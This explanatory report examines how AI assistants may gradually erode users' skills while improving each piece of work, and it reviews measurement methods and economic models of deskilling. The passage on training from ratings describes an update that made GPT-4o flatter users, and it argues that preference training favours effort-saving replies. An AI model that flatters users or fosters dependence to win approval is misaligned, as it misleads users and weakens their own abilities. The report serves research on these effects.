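# Trajectory harms from AI: how steady help can hide a gradual loss of skill

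## What a trajectory harm is

A trajectory harm is harm that a series of interactions with an AI system causes, even though no reviewer would judge any single interaction harmful. This report is about one such harm, a gradual loss of ability. An AI assistant may improve every piece of work a person does with it, while the person slowly becomes less able to do that work alone. Researchers disagree about how often this happens and whether it matters when it does, and some think the answer depends mainly on how the assistant helps.

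Suppose an analyst who writes a monthly report for the board of an energy company starts using an AI assistant in January. Her manager marks each report out of 100, and her marks with the assistant rise from 75 in January to 85 in December. In each of those two months she also writes one report without the assistant, and her marks for these fall from 70 to 60. (The figures are invented.) Her marks with the assistant measure her assisted performance, which is how well she does the task with the AI available. Her marks without it measure her unassisted performance, which is how well she does the same task with the AI removed. Unassisted performance is the measure of skill used throughout.

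Her fall from 70 to 60 is skill loss, a decline in an ability she already had. Many writers call this deskilling. A trainee who joined the company in the same month has no such ability to lose, but he may experience missed learning, the failure to acquire an ability he would have gained by practising without the AI.

Both of them are engaged in cognitive offloading, which means handing part of a mental task to a tool or another person. Writing down a telephone number is also offloading, and people generally gain by it. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues, 2026) draws on earlier psychological work to argue that outside resources can remove needless burden and improve performance, so dependence on a tool is not in itself deterioration. Much may depend on which part of the task the analyst hands over. If she asks for a paragraph on gas prices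 and pastes it in, she has received answer-giving help, which supplies the solution. If the assistant asks her which price movement would change the board's decision and she then writes the paragraph herself, she has received guided help, which offers hints, questions or explanations and leaves the solution to the user. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) treats this difference as more important for later skill than whether an AI is available at all.

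The manager's mark on each report is a snapshot evaluation, which scores an AI output, a conversation or a finished task at one moment. Twelve of these marks in a row don't reveal the decline in the writer's skill, because each includes the assistant's contribution. Detecting the decline takes a longitudinal study, which measures the same people, or comparable groups, repeatedly over time. The two reports she wrote with the assistant switched off served as unassisted probes, which are short scheduled tests taken without AI during a longitudinal study.

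### Performance and learning

Psychologists who study learning met a version of this problem long before AI assistants existed. In *Learning Versus Performance*, Soderstrom and Bjork (2015) reviewed decades of experiments that distinguish learning from performance. They define learning as a relatively permanent change in knowledge or behaviour that a person can apply in new settings. Performance is what an observer can measure during practice or just after it, and it fluctuates for many reasons unrelated to lasting change.

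Learning and performance can each change without the other. In a 1930 experiment, Tolman and Honzik put three groups of rats in a maze every day for 17 days. One group found food at the end of the maze every day, another never did, and the third found food only from day 11. Until then, the third group made as many errors as the rats that never got food. Their errors then dropped at once to about the level of the rats fed every day. They had been learning the maze before day 11, although their performance didn't show it.

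The opposite case, in which people perform well but learn little, is closer to the analyst's. In an experiment that Baker published in 1968, people practised following a target with a joystick, some of them with another person physically guiding their movements. The guided group did better during training and on the first tests. Six weeks later the unguided group did better, and the guided group did no better than people who had only watched. In a later study of cricketers, a harness meant to correct their bowling had a similar effect, improving technique in the short term but giving no lasting benefit over bowling without it. Studies of memory for words show a similar pattern. Thompson, Wenger and Bartling found in 1978 that people who had studied material repeatedly recalled 50% of it after five minutes, against 28% for people who had tested themselves instead. Two days later the self-testers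 were slightly ahead, 25% to 23%.

Part of the explanation is that retrieving something from memory makes it easier to retrieve again, so a learner who is given the answer misses that practice. If the same holds for AI assistance, help that gives answers should raise scores during practice and do less, or nothing, for unassisted performance afterwards. This is still a prediction, because most of these experiments used small tasks and intervals of days or weeks, while a board report draws on many skills at once. The experiments also studied people acquiring an ability, so they are better evidence for how people could fail to learn a skill than for how someone could lose a skill they have used for ten years.

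### Why skill loss and missed learning need different evidence

*AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, defines deskilling as the atrophy of a skill the learner once had, caused by sustained disuse while an AI does the work. It calls deskilling the most visible of the failures it considers, because earlier assessments showed competence and later ones show the decline. This is true only if someone assessed the learner earlier, without the AI. If the analyst's manager had never seen an unassisted report from January, the manager would have had nothing to compare with the 60 in December.

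A person can miss learning even while improving. Suppose the trainee's unassisted marks rise from 40 to 55 over the year, while those of similar trainees who worked without the assistant rise from 40 to 70. Anyone looking only at his record would be satisfied, but he is 15 points short of where he could have been. Evidence of missed learning therefore always involves comparing different people, whereas evidence of skill loss starts with comparing one person with her earlier self.

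Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues give two reasons why it cannot end there. First, a drop in performance when the AI is taken away does not prove that the person has changed. In December the analyst scores 85 with the assistant and 60 without it, but the 25-point gap may simply be what the assistant contributes. If she had also scored 60 without it in January, the gap would be just as wide and she would have lost nothing. Second, people who do not use the AI also change over time. If colleagues who never used the assistant fell from 70 to 65 over the same year, perhaps because the reports had become harder to write, then half of her ten-point fall has nothing to do with AI.

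Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, turn this comparison into a quantity that an experiment can estimate. They call it the skilling effect, and in simplified notation it is

λ(t) = average of [ Y(AI before t, no AI at t) − Y(no AI before t, no AI at t) ]

where Y is the outcome of a decision and t is the moment of measurement. The first term describes people who have had assistance on every decision so far and lose it now. The second describes the same people had they never had it. Nobody lives through both histories, so a study has to assign different people to each and compare the groups. For the analyst and her colleagues the estimate would be 60 − 65, or −5. A negative value can come from skill loss, from missed learning or from a mixture, and only the starting level of unassisted performance can tell these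 apart. Nor does one reading reveal whether the difference lasts; an ability may return after a few weeks of practice.

The studies that make such comparisons use a handful of statistical terms:

- A randomised trial assigns people to conditions by chance, so that on average the groups differ only in the treatment, here the AI.
- An observational study compares people as they are found, with and without AI, so that other differences between them may explain the result.
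- A confidence interval is a range of plausible values around an estimate; the method behind a 95% interval captures the true value in about 95 of 100 repetitions.
- An odds ratio divides the odds of an event in one group by its odds in another, and a value of 1 means no difference.
- A standardised effect size divides the difference between two groups by the typical spread of scores (the standard deviation), so that a ten-point difference on a test with a spread of 20 points becomes 0.5.

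### What snapshot evaluations usually score

In most safety tests of AI models, a person or another program judges a single reply to a prompt. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (Morrin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of CounselBench, a careful mental health test built with clinicians that mostly assesses single counselling replies. Other tests cover a whole conversation, but usually a short one. The newer methods that Morrin and colleagues describe tend to use five turns, while the troubling conversations that clinicians hear about can run to hundreds of exchanges over days or weeks. Even a test that covers several turns may label only the last answer.

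Benchmarks score a model working alone, for instance on how accurately it reads a set of medical images, so they don't measure what a doctor would do with its advice. Trials that pair a person with an algorithm come closer to the analyst's situation, but few track how the person adapts. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 (18.6%) addressed how users' behaviour changes with repeated use.

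Developers also use ratings from users, who score a conversation or pick the better of two replies. These ratings are used to test the model and to train it through reinforcement learning from human feedback. Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) object in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* that such ratings capture how satisfied people are at the time and may reveal little about whether the help strengthens or weakens their abilities. Research on learning gives this objection some support. Soderstrom and Bjork found that people often take their performance during practice as a reliable guide to how much they have learned. An analyst who rates the assistant highly in December could be right that it helped with her report but wrong about its effect on her own skills.

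Snapshot evaluations are still the right way to find harms that are visible in a single reply, such as dangerous instructions. But they don't measure what the person reading the reply can do without help.

### Where the idea comes from

*The AI Deskilling Paradox*, in Communications of the ACM, traces concern about deskilling to the late nineteenth century, when factory machinery began to replace human labour on a large scale. That concern was largely about lost jobs and the pay that went with them. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) asked instead what happens to workers who keep their jobs. She wrote mainly about process plants, where automatic controls had taken over normal running and an operator stayed on to monitor them and step in when something went wrong.

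She wrote that an experienced operator brings a plant to a new setting smoothly and with few actions, whereas an inexperienced one makes it swing back and forth around the target. But physical skills deteriorate without use, so a formerly experienced operator who has spent his time monitoring may now be an inexperienced one. Knowledge of how the plant behaves is also hard to retrieve unless people use it often. And operators are called to take over when the plant is already behaving strangely, which requires more skill than usual.

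Bainbridge also raised the problem of missed learning. Former manual operators monitored the automated plants of her day, and she reported a concern that these systems were "riding on their skills", which later generations could not be expected to have. She suggested that operators run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift or, failing that, train on a simulator. At one plant she knew of, operators already switched the process to manual on night shifts unless managers were there to stop them.

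The argument reached AI testing some forty years later. In *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems*, Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues (2024) used the term "interaction harms" for gradual changes in people's behaviour, beliefs or relationships that develop through repeated interaction with an AI system. Each response may look benign while the effects add up. They built on work by Alberts and others on the ethics of AI systems as social actors, and included overreliance on AI for mental tasks among these harms. Their central complaint was that testing a model's output is not a valid way to measure its effect on people, which requires measuring the people themselves. They proposed interactive tests that follow a model through many turns of dialogue, together with measures of the effect on users.

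In 2026 several groups wrote about these harms in terms that only partly overlap. *Position* (2026), which argues for optimising language models for users' well-being, uses the term "trajectory-level harms" and counts gradual over-reliance and reduced self-efficacy (belief in one's own competence) among them. In *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) define an interaction trajectory as the exchanges together with their timing and context, the system's adaptations and the changes in the user. They call the habit of underestimating such harms "trajectory neglect". By their definition, even a complete log of the analyst's conversations would be only part of her trajectory, because it would not include the changes in her. In *Long-term Measurements*, Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) prefer "longitudinal effects", meaning effects that grow stronger,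 or only appear, with longer use. They sort the risks into socio-affective, cognitive, epistemic and clinical, and class deskilling as cognitive.

Emotional dependence on a chatbot and beliefs that drift over weeks of conversation can also build up through exchanges that each seem acceptable. Morrin and colleagues describe cases that ended in delusion or suicidal crisis. Those harms need their own clinical measures. This report is about loss of ability, which can be measured by how well people work after the AI is taken away.

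## The case that snapshot evaluations miss a real loss

The analyst's manager received a good report every month and had no obvious reason to ask for one written without the assistant. Several groups of researchers think AI developers are in much the same position and therefore underestimate gradual harms. Li and colleagues, who make the most general version of this claim, use the term "trajectory neglect" for underestimating harms that depend on a history of use. They argue that it happens when safety work focuses on vivid catastrophes, single outputs or identifiable incidents. They warn against concluding that a system is safe for sustained use just because testers found no unacceptable reply in their sample.

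They give three reasons why gradual harms escape notice. The first is that the harms are hard to observe. A tester can copy a dangerous answer and show it to a colleague, but a slow change in how much someone relies on an assistant is harder to inspect. The second is that the harms are hard to attribute, because users bring their own needs and habits to the conversation. If someone becomes more isolated while using a chatbot, the chatbot may have contributed, the person may have turned to it because they were isolated, or both. Similarly, an analyst who delegates a great deal may be losing her skill, or she may delegate because she never had much of it. The third is that the harms are hard to measure. A test of outputs has a clear target and a repeatable scoring method, but anyone studying people must first choose an outcome, a duration, a starting level and the size of change that matters.

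Mitchell and colleagues call such gradual risks diachronic, as opposed to synchronic risks, which are visible at one point in time. They think that work on alignment, which tries to make models behave as people intend, has concentrated on synchronic risks. In their example, a user who mentions signs of mental distress ten times in one conversation may be curious, but one who mentions them once a week for ten weeks may have a worsening problem, even though the amount of text is about the same. Delegation could follow a similar pattern. It means very little if the analyst hands over one paragraph, but if she hands over a hundred in a row, she may have stopped writing.

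Both are position papers, and neither measures anyone's skill. Four narrower arguments connect the general worry to the loss of an ability.

### Good results can hide falling skill

Suppose a person succeeds at a share s of tasks on her own, and the AI repairs a share a of the tasks she would have failed. Then

assisted success = s + (1 − s)a

Say the analyst gets 80% of the calculations in her report right by herself, and the assistant repairs half of the rest. Her assisted success is 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.90. A year later she gets only 60% right by herself, but a better model now repairs 90% of her failures, so her assisted success is 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.90 = 0.96. She makes twice as many errors as before, but the share of calculations that are wrong when they reach the board has fallen from 10% to 4%. Anyone who looks only at the finished reports will see this improvement and miss her loss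 of skill.

The model doesn't have to improve for this to happen. Each point of skill she loses lowers her assisted success by only 1 − a of a point, so less of the loss shows up in her work when the assistant is better. If the assistant repairs 90% of failures throughout, a fall in s from 0.80 to 0.60 lowers assisted success from 0.98 to 0.96, which a manager could easily put down to chance. If it repairs only half, the same fall in skill lowers assisted success from 0.90 to 0.80.

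The formula assumes that the AI never spoils work the person got right, and that a does not depend on s. The second assumption is doubtful. Denton and colleagues point out that people need expertise to write good prompts and to check and refine the output. If the analyst also becomes worse at spotting bad repairs, and a drops from 0.90 to 0.70 while s drops to 0.60, her assisted success falls from 0.98 to 0.88 and somebody may notice. The loss is therefore hardest to notice when the assistant needs little supervision, which may also be when losing the skill matters least.

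There is some evidence from real settings that results can improve while skill declines. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (Ehsan, McNutt and Passi, 2026) reports a year-long study of cancer specialists using AI at work. It describes AI as strengthening their performance while eroding the underlying expertise, and calls the early effects "asymptomatic" because they gave little sign of the skill atrophy that followed. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews work by Rismanchian and colleagues on 3.2 million interactions with an online learning platform. After the release of ChatGPT, students' retention scores fell when a proctor was watching, while scores without a proctor rose. This roughly fits the formula if students were using ChatGPT whenever they could. But the data are observational, and other things about the students and their courses may have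 changed over the same period.

### One session may change too little to detect

Perhaps a tester could avoid the problem by measuring people without AI, immediately after they have used it once. The difficulty is that one session may do very little. Suppose it lowers a person's unassisted score by 0.1 point on a test with a standard deviation of 10 points. A researcher assigns people at random to work with or without the AI and then tests everyone alone. The usual formula for the number of people needed in each group is

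n = 2 (1.96 + 0.84)² σ² / δ²

where σ is the standard deviation and δ is the true difference between the groups. The figure 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of a false alarm, and 0.84 to a power of 80%, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. Together the constants come to about 15.7. With σ = 10 and δ = 0.1, the researcher needs about 157,000 people per group.

If each session takes away another 0.1 point, the loss after a hundred sessions is 10 points, and 16 people per group are enough to detect it. The number of people needed is inversely proportional to the square of the loss, so a study with ten times as many sessions needs a hundredth as many people.

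| Sessions | Total loss in points | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 157,000 |
| 10 | 1 | 1,570 |
| 30 | 3 | 175 |
| 100 | 10 | 16 |

Testing everyone beforehand would help, but not enough to make the one-session study practical. If scores before and after correlate at 0.8, the researcher still needs about 56,500 people per group.

All of this assumes that losses add up linearly, which they may not. If people recover between sessions, nothing accumulates for a longer study to detect. If the loss levels off at 3 points, the researcher needs 175 people per group however long the study runs. If it grows with the square root of the number of sessions, a hundred sessions produce a loss of 1 point and the study needs 1,570 people per group. The loss could also accelerate, since a person who feels less able may delegate more. The arithmetic doesn't show which of these patterns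 is more likely.

Some existing experiments complicate the argument because they found an effect after one session. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, a 2026 paper on arithmetic and reading comprehension, found that people who worked with an AI for 10 to 15 minutes and then lost access to it did worse, and gave up more often, than people who had never had it. Fan puts the drop at about 0.42 standard deviations across 1,222 participants, an effect that a study could detect with around 90 people per group.

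A drop of that size can't be adding up linearly, because on the test in the calculation it would be about 4 points a session, or 420 points after a hundred sessions. So either most of the drop fades soon after the session or the damage levels off. Losing the AI halfway through may discourage people for a few minutes without changing what they can do. The calculation concerns only the part of the effect that lasts, and a lasting loss of 0.1 point could easily go unnoticed within a temporary drop of 4. The experimenters warn of damage to human capabilities only "if such effects accumulate" with sustained use.

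Fan also expects smaller effects in ordinary coursework than in trials, and recommends planning for 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations. By the formula above, detecting effects of that size takes about 390 to 1,570 people per group. The real figure would be higher, because students in one class resemble each other and records of how they used the AI contain errors. Fan estimates that such a study would need thousands of participants.

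### Tests score the reply and leave out the person

A larger sample won't reveal a gradual loss of skill if the study measures something else. Most measures of people working with AI track immediate results or satisfaction, according to *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (2026). Even benchmarks meant to measure effects on people often score isolated replies, according to *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026). Studies that do follow people over repeated decisions tend to measure whether they trust the AI to the right degree. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) explains that this is a different question from whether they keep their skills. For example, the analyst could learn exactly when to trust her assistant while losing the ability to work without it.

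Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, use the term "temporal collapse" for the mistake of treating short-term or assisted performance as lasting ability. They want evaluators to report utility instead, which they define as

U = C(after) − C(before)

where C is how capable a particular user is of reaching a particular goal in a particular setting. They allow two choices for the "before" term, and the choice can reverse the result. Set against her unassisted mark in the same month, the analyst's assisted mark in December gives a utility of +25, which is the assistant's contribution. Set against her unassisted mark in January, her unassisted mark in December gives −10.

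Mondal and Bhardwaj's main illustration is an imaginary company deciding whether to give 5,000 engineers a coding assistant. The vendor reports that the assistant passes 89% of benchmark problems and that engineers close tickets 32% faster, and the company would buy it based on those figures. They then imagine an evaluation that follows each group of users over time and gives a utility of +0.4 for senior engineers, −0.3 for juniors and −0.5 for security review. These numbers are invented to illustrate what such an evaluation could reveal, so they aren't evidence that coding assistants have these effects. The paper also collects 28 real deployments in which good benchmark results did not lead to good outcomes, six of which it classes as temporal collapse. It presents these cases to illustrate failure, so they can't show how common failure is.

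The same omission affects the largest records of AI use. Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, has built its Economic Index from over four million conversations. Fan observes that such records show what tasks people bring, how they work with the AI and what it produces, but not whether they could later do the task alone. Experiments on learning do test people alone, but with at most about a thousand participants. Fan calls this mismatch the stock–formation gap because the large records mostly cover people using skills they already have (the stock) and seldom show whether anyone is forming new ones.

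One set of these records covers 574,740 student conversations. Nearly half are labeled as cases where the student gave an instruction and took the output with minimal engagement. This may be answer-giving help on a large scale, but a student who asks for a finished proof and then studies it line by line could leave the same record as one who hands it in unread. Fan notes that nobody has yet validated the link between these labels and what students learn.

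### Approval in the moment is also a training signal

Because developers also train assistants on people's ratings, what the ratings leave out can affect how assistants behave. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers take people's choices between pairs of replies and fit a reward function r, which gives each reply a score, so that the scores predict the choices. A common version is

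probability of preferring A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Suppose A is a finished paragraph on gas prices and B is a question that would help the analyst write the paragraph herself. If raters prefer A in 70% of comparisons, the formula gives A a reward about 0.85 higher than B's. Training then adjusts the model to produce more replies like A, and the calculation doesn't account for what the analyst will be able to write in December.

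Denton and colleagues call this reliance on immediate preferences "alignment myopia". They expect it to favour replies that save effort, finish a task sooner or make users feel capable. Some developers also train models on written principles, which reduces dependence on ratings, but Denton and colleagues point out that these methods still mostly judge one output at a time.

*Position*, the paper that argues for optimising models for well-being, explains that training on the later outcome is hard because of credit assignment, which means working out which of many earlier actions produced a late result. If the analyst does badly on an unassisted test in December, it is hard to say which of several hundred replies contributed. The test result arrives once, while ratings can arrive after every reply, so training tends to follow the ratings. Companies also have a commercial incentive to follow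 the ratings when they charge by use or set targets for keeping users.

An episode at OpenAI shows how this can go wrong. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and users soon complained that it flattered them. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* explains that the update "focused too much on short-term feedback". The signals the company used included users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It admits that it did not fully account for how people's interactions with ChatGPT evolve over time. Its pre-release tests had missed the problem. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news account, some testers felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because users who tried it had rated it well.

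This is good evidence that short-term approval can make a model behave in ways its developer doesn't want, and that ordinary tests can miss it. It is weaker evidence about skill, because the fault was flattery and users noticed it quickly enough for OpenAI to withdraw the update. A slow loss of ability might produce no complaints. A study of 1.5 million Claude conversations by Sharma and colleagues is more relevant. It found that users gave higher ratings to exchanges with more potential to weaken their judgement or control, but those ratings don't measure users' ability afterwards.

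Users also don't always prefer the finished answer. A student preparing for an exam may well prefer a hint, and the main assistants now offer learning modes that give hints first. By mid-2026, Fan had found no public evaluation of what people learn from any of these modes. The argument from approval is therefore about what most users reward most of the time, and it would be weaker for a product whose users mainly want to learn.

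### What the argument establishes

These arguments give good reason to think that snapshots cannot rule out a loss of skill, but they do not establish that the loss occurs, because they apply equally well to a gain. If working with a good assistant raised the analyst's unassisted success from 0.80 to 0.90, and the assistant fixed 90% of her remaining failures, her assisted success would rise only from 0.98 to 0.99, and her manager would miss the improvement too. Such gains do happen. Fan describes a trial of 211 students by Contractor and Reyes in which access to an assistant raised unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later.

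The researchers who make the case concede much of this. Fan says explicitly that existing measurements are not enough to determine whether AI erodes skill across the population, and reads the experiments as ranging from clear harm to clear benefit. Li and colleagues say their paper identifies mechanisms to investigate and does not assume that repeated use is harmful. They add that a change in a user is not in itself a harm, because people often seek advice in order to change. Denton and colleagues accept that training on preferences is only one of many influences, that long-term outcomes are hard to trace to a model's behaviour, and that carefully designed AI can support learning.

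*Position* makes the largest concession, perhaps unnecessarily. Its main concern is advice about people's lives, and it accepts immediate preference as a reasonable objective for coding, summarising and other productivity tasks because users can judge such work at once. That would exempt most of the work the analyst does. Users can judge whether code runs correctly, but this doesn't show that they have learned anything. Fan also reports a trial by Shen and Tamkin in which software engineers who learned a new programming library with AI scored 17% lower on a later quiz than those who learned it without AI.

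A sceptic might reply that it is too easy to allege a harm that ordinary tests can't detect, since one could say the same of almost any technology. Li and colleagues accept part of this, and require anyone who alleges a harm to name the adverse outcome and examine its relationship to AI use. They use a four-week trial of chatbot use, run by Fang and colleagues, to illustrate how to read such results. The assigned types of chatbot and conversation made no significant difference to participants' psychological and social outcomes. Participants who chose to use the chatbot more did have worse outcomes, but because the researchers hadn't assigned the heavier use, the trial can't show whether it was the cause. Following people over time therefore doesn't guarantee that researchers will find a harm or its cause.

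Fan states in advance what would count as evidence of harm or benefit. It would be evidence of harm if students who leave most of the drafting and checking to the AI later do worse alone, and if heavier use goes with larger deficits. This pattern would also have to hold after researchers account for differences between students, when they repeat the study elsewhere, and in experiments that vary the kind of help. It would be evidence of benefit if students who use AI but do the thinking themselves save time and do at least as well alone as others. These criteria make it possible for a study to refute the claim. Until someone runs such a study, the lack of a visible problem in assisted work should hardly change anyone's estimate of how common the loss is.

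### Whether enough snapshots would do

Collecting more snapshots would not be enough to fix the problem with snapshot evaluations. Companies already hold millions of conversations, many from people who have used the same assistant for years, but arranging a person's conversations by date may not produce a longitudinal study.

Snapshot evaluations can reveal a loss of skill only if some of them test the person without assistance. Every assisted score combines two unknowns, the share of cases the person gets right alone (s) and the share of the person's errors that the assistant repairs (a). A score of 0.96 could come from an analyst who gets 60% right alone with an assistant that repairs 90% of the errors, or from an analyst who gets 92% right alone with an assistant that repairs half. Collecting more assisted scores would make the 0.96 more precise but would not distinguish the two cases.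 An unassisted test measures s directly.

Researchers could instead try to hold a constant. *The Dynamic Organization of Sustained Human-AI Cognition* (2026) recommends periodic tests that use either no AI or a fixed model under controlled conditions, so that a change in the person does not get mixed up with an improvement in the AI. If a is known and stays the same, s can be recovered as

s = (assisted success − a) / (1 − a)

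This works poorly with a good assistant. When a is 0.90, a 1-point error in measuring assisted success becomes a 10-point error in s. The researcher would also have to know what share of this person's failures the assistant repairs, which isn't the same as the assistant's benchmark score.

Mondal and Bhardwaj welcome better benchmarks, but point out that even a harder static benchmark doesn't track changes in users. They also value monitoring after release, but note that it detects harm only once people have suffered it. Monitoring that looks only at outputs can also miss a loss of skill, just as the manager's marks do. Mitchell and colleagues compare records from controlled trials, everyday use and simulated users. For detecting a loss of skill, the choice among these sources matters little if nobody tests a real person unassisted.

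An unassisted test can isolate a change in skill only if it resembles earlier unassisted tests closely enough that the person is the main thing that could have changed. Fan used public records that linked 181 university students' conversations with an AI assistant to their course grades. The students scored much higher on assignments, where they could use AI, than on proctored exams, where they could not. But the assignments and exams also differed in format, timing and stakes, so Fan could not attribute the gap to AI.

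## How help that pays each time can still lower skill

The analyst could gain from her assistant on every report and still become a worse writer, if she also loses some practice with each report she hands over. Several researchers have turned this idea into equations. These show which assumptions the conclusion depends on, some of which can be measured, but they can't show that anyone has lost skill.

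### Decay against practice

The simplest model comes from *The Comfort Trap*, a 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, an online discussion site. Delegation removes a fraction d of a person's skill each day, and deliberate practice, at a rate g, restores some of it. The figures in the post fit a rule in which practice closes a fraction g of the gap between the person's skill and its peak. If S is skill as a share of the peak,

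S tomorrow = S − dS + g(1 − S)

Skill stops changing when the daily loss, dS, equals the daily gain, g(1 − S). This happens at

S = g / (d + g)

With d at 3% and g at 1%, skill settles at 0.01/0.04, or 25% of the peak. Doubling practice, so that g is 2%, raises this to 40%. The starting level doesn't affect where skill settles. At the original rates, an expert declines to 25% and a beginner improves only to that same level.

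These percentages are illustrative, and the post expresses more confidence in the direction of the trend than in the exact rates. The rates are probably much too high. At a combined rate of 4% a day, an expert would fall halfway to her new level in 17 days and have 27% of her peak skill after three months. Lower rates could lead to the same final level of 25%, which depends only on the ratio of d to g, but the fall might take years.

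A bigger problem is that the post defines d as the fraction of the skill that a person delegates that day, which treats whatever she delegates as lost. An analyst who hands over 3% of her writing on Monday is not a 3% worse writer on Tuesday. How much she loses depends on how quickly the skill fades without practice, which needs its own parameter. The model also takes her delegation as given, although a better assistant would presumably lead her to delegate more.

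### Less effort, less skill and sometimes less output

*Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong, 2026) models a worker who chooses how hard to work. The input to a task is her effort plus what her skill and the AI contribute together. Each extra unit of input adds less output than the one before, so she stops when the added output is no longer worth the added effort. Suppose she stops at 10 units of input. If her skill and the AI supply 7 units, she supplies 3 units of effort. If a better AI raises their contribution to 9, she supplies 1. She produces as much as before with less effort, so she is better off that day.

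Aouad and colleagues treat skill as a ladder. A worker climbs to the next rung at a rate that rises with her effort, and slips down a rung at a constant rate μ, the decay rate. In the long run,

share of people on a rung / share on the rung below = climbing rate from the rung below / μ

A better AI reduces effort at every skill level where people still make an effort, so they gain skill more slowly and more of them end up at the lowest levels. Aouad and colleagues prove that this happens for any production function with diminishing returns. But the result follows almost directly from the assumption that AI replaces effort, so it should not persuade anyone who doubts that assumption.

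Total output may or may not fall as well. In an invented example with two rungs, beginners' skill supplies 2 units of input and experts' skill supplies 6. The first 10 units of input produce 10 points of output each, and further units produce 5 each. Each unit of effort counts as a loss of 6 points, so everyone aims for 10 units of input. The climbing rate is 0.02 plus 0.2 for each unit of effort, and μ is 1.

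| Units from the AI | Beginner's effort | Share who are experts | Beginner's output | Expert's output | Average output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 62% | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 6 | 2 | 30% | 100 | 110 | 103.0 |
| 8 | 0 | 2% | 100 | 120 | 100.4 |
| 9 | 0 | 2% | 105 | 125 | 105.4 |

When the AI improves from 6 units to 8, beginners produce as much as before and experts produce more, yet average output falls because hardly any experts are left. Aouad and colleagues compare this to Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds within every subgroup reverses when the subgroups are combined. At 9 units, the AI raises beginners' output too, and the average recovers.

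Output falls only if extra assistance reduces skill development proportionally more than it widens the higher rung's advantage in output, and if skill also decays quickly enough. For a ladder with two rungs, Aouad and colleagues calculate the exact decay rate below which more assistance never reduces output. For longer ladders, they prove a decline only when decay is fast enough. They also prove that the fall in output can be arbitrarily large, but the proof relies on choosing a suitable production function, so it doesn't show how likely a large fall is.

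Workers in this model care only about the present, but according to Aouad and colleagues, output can fall even when workers take their future skill into account.

### Why a more reliable AI demands more deliberate practice

So far the AI has always worked. Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026), in *Managing the Human Fallback*, consider an AI that fails with probability f, leaving the worker to do the task alone. The firm chooses her engagement h, the extent to which work passes through her when it could be left to the AI. For a worker whose skill is below the AI's level, the share of the gap that she closes in each period is

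(1 − f) × [h(lf + e) − e]

where l is a learning rate and e an erosion rate. If this is negative, she falls further behind. Her skill holds steady when the bracket is zero, which gives

h = e / (lf + e)

In one of their illustrations, l is 0.5 and e is 0.3. To keep her skill constant, she then needs engagement of 57% if the AI fails 45% of the time, 86% if it fails 10% of the time, and 98% if it fails 1% of the time. Failures give her practice, so when they become rare, the firm has to provide the practice deliberately. Bainbridge made much the same observation about operators of automated plants.

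The firm's reason for engaging its workers weakens at the same time. Engaging someone who is worse than the AI lowers output today, and a firm whose workers cannot leave does so only to have a competent person available when the AI fails. As failures become rarer, this firm engages its workers less, just when they need more engagement to keep their skill. It concentrates the remaining engagement on the least skilled, because they have the most to learn and bringing them up to a useful level costs the firm least.

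A labour market may change this. Singh and colleagues assume that firms pay standard wages, so they compete for workers through the skills their jobs build. This gives firms a reason to engage people just below the AI's level, because additional skill is worth most elsewhere for those people. But workers take their skill with them when they leave. If they respond only weakly to differences in what jobs teach, firms engage them less than a firm would if its workers could not leave.

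Singh and colleagues assume that people learn fastest when the AI fails some of the time, because a worker then has both useful output to study and occasions to work alone. If she learned equally well from any working AI, however rarely it failed, the engagement she needed would not depend on reliability and would always be e/(l + e). Singh and colleagues also assume that workers at or above the AI's level keep their skill, so their model cannot explain skill loss in an expert who is better than her assistant.

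### The augmentation trap

Caosun and Aral look at the conflict between employer and worker over a whole career. In *The Augmentation Trap* (Caosun and Aral, 2026), whose first version of April 2026 is the basis for the figures here, a decision-maker sets the share u of a worker's tasks for which she uses AI. If S is her skill, measured as her output without AI, her output is

(1 − u)S + (α + βS − γu)u

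The first part is her own work. In the second, α is what the AI adds no matter who uses it, and βS is what it adds because she has the judgement to use it well. The last term, γu, accounts for the smaller gains from additional use, since people delegate the easiest tasks first. Drafting reports from a template has a high α and a low β. Client strategy is the reverse, because a consultant has to know what to ask.

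Her skill changes at the rate

κ[P(1 − u) − S]

where P is her potential and κ is the speed at which she learns and forgets. Skill settles at P(1 − u), so an analyst who uses AI for half her work ends up at half her potential. This is the formula from the forum post with d = κu and g = κ(1 − u), except that the speed of forgetting is now separate from the amount of delegation.

A person who understands all this may still choose to use AI. One of Caosun and Aral's graphs is based on β, γ and P of 1, κ of 0.3 a year, and a decision-maker who discounts future output at 10% a year. If α is 1, the best choice is to use AI for 12.5% of the work. Output immediately rises by 11%, then declines as skill fades. It drops below its original level after about seven years and ends up 1.6% lower. The choice is rational because the early gains outweigh the later losses at that discount rate. Caosun and Aral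 call this outcome steady-state loss. With these values, it occurs when α is between 0.75 and 1.25. Below that range nobody adopts the AI, and above it output is permanently higher.

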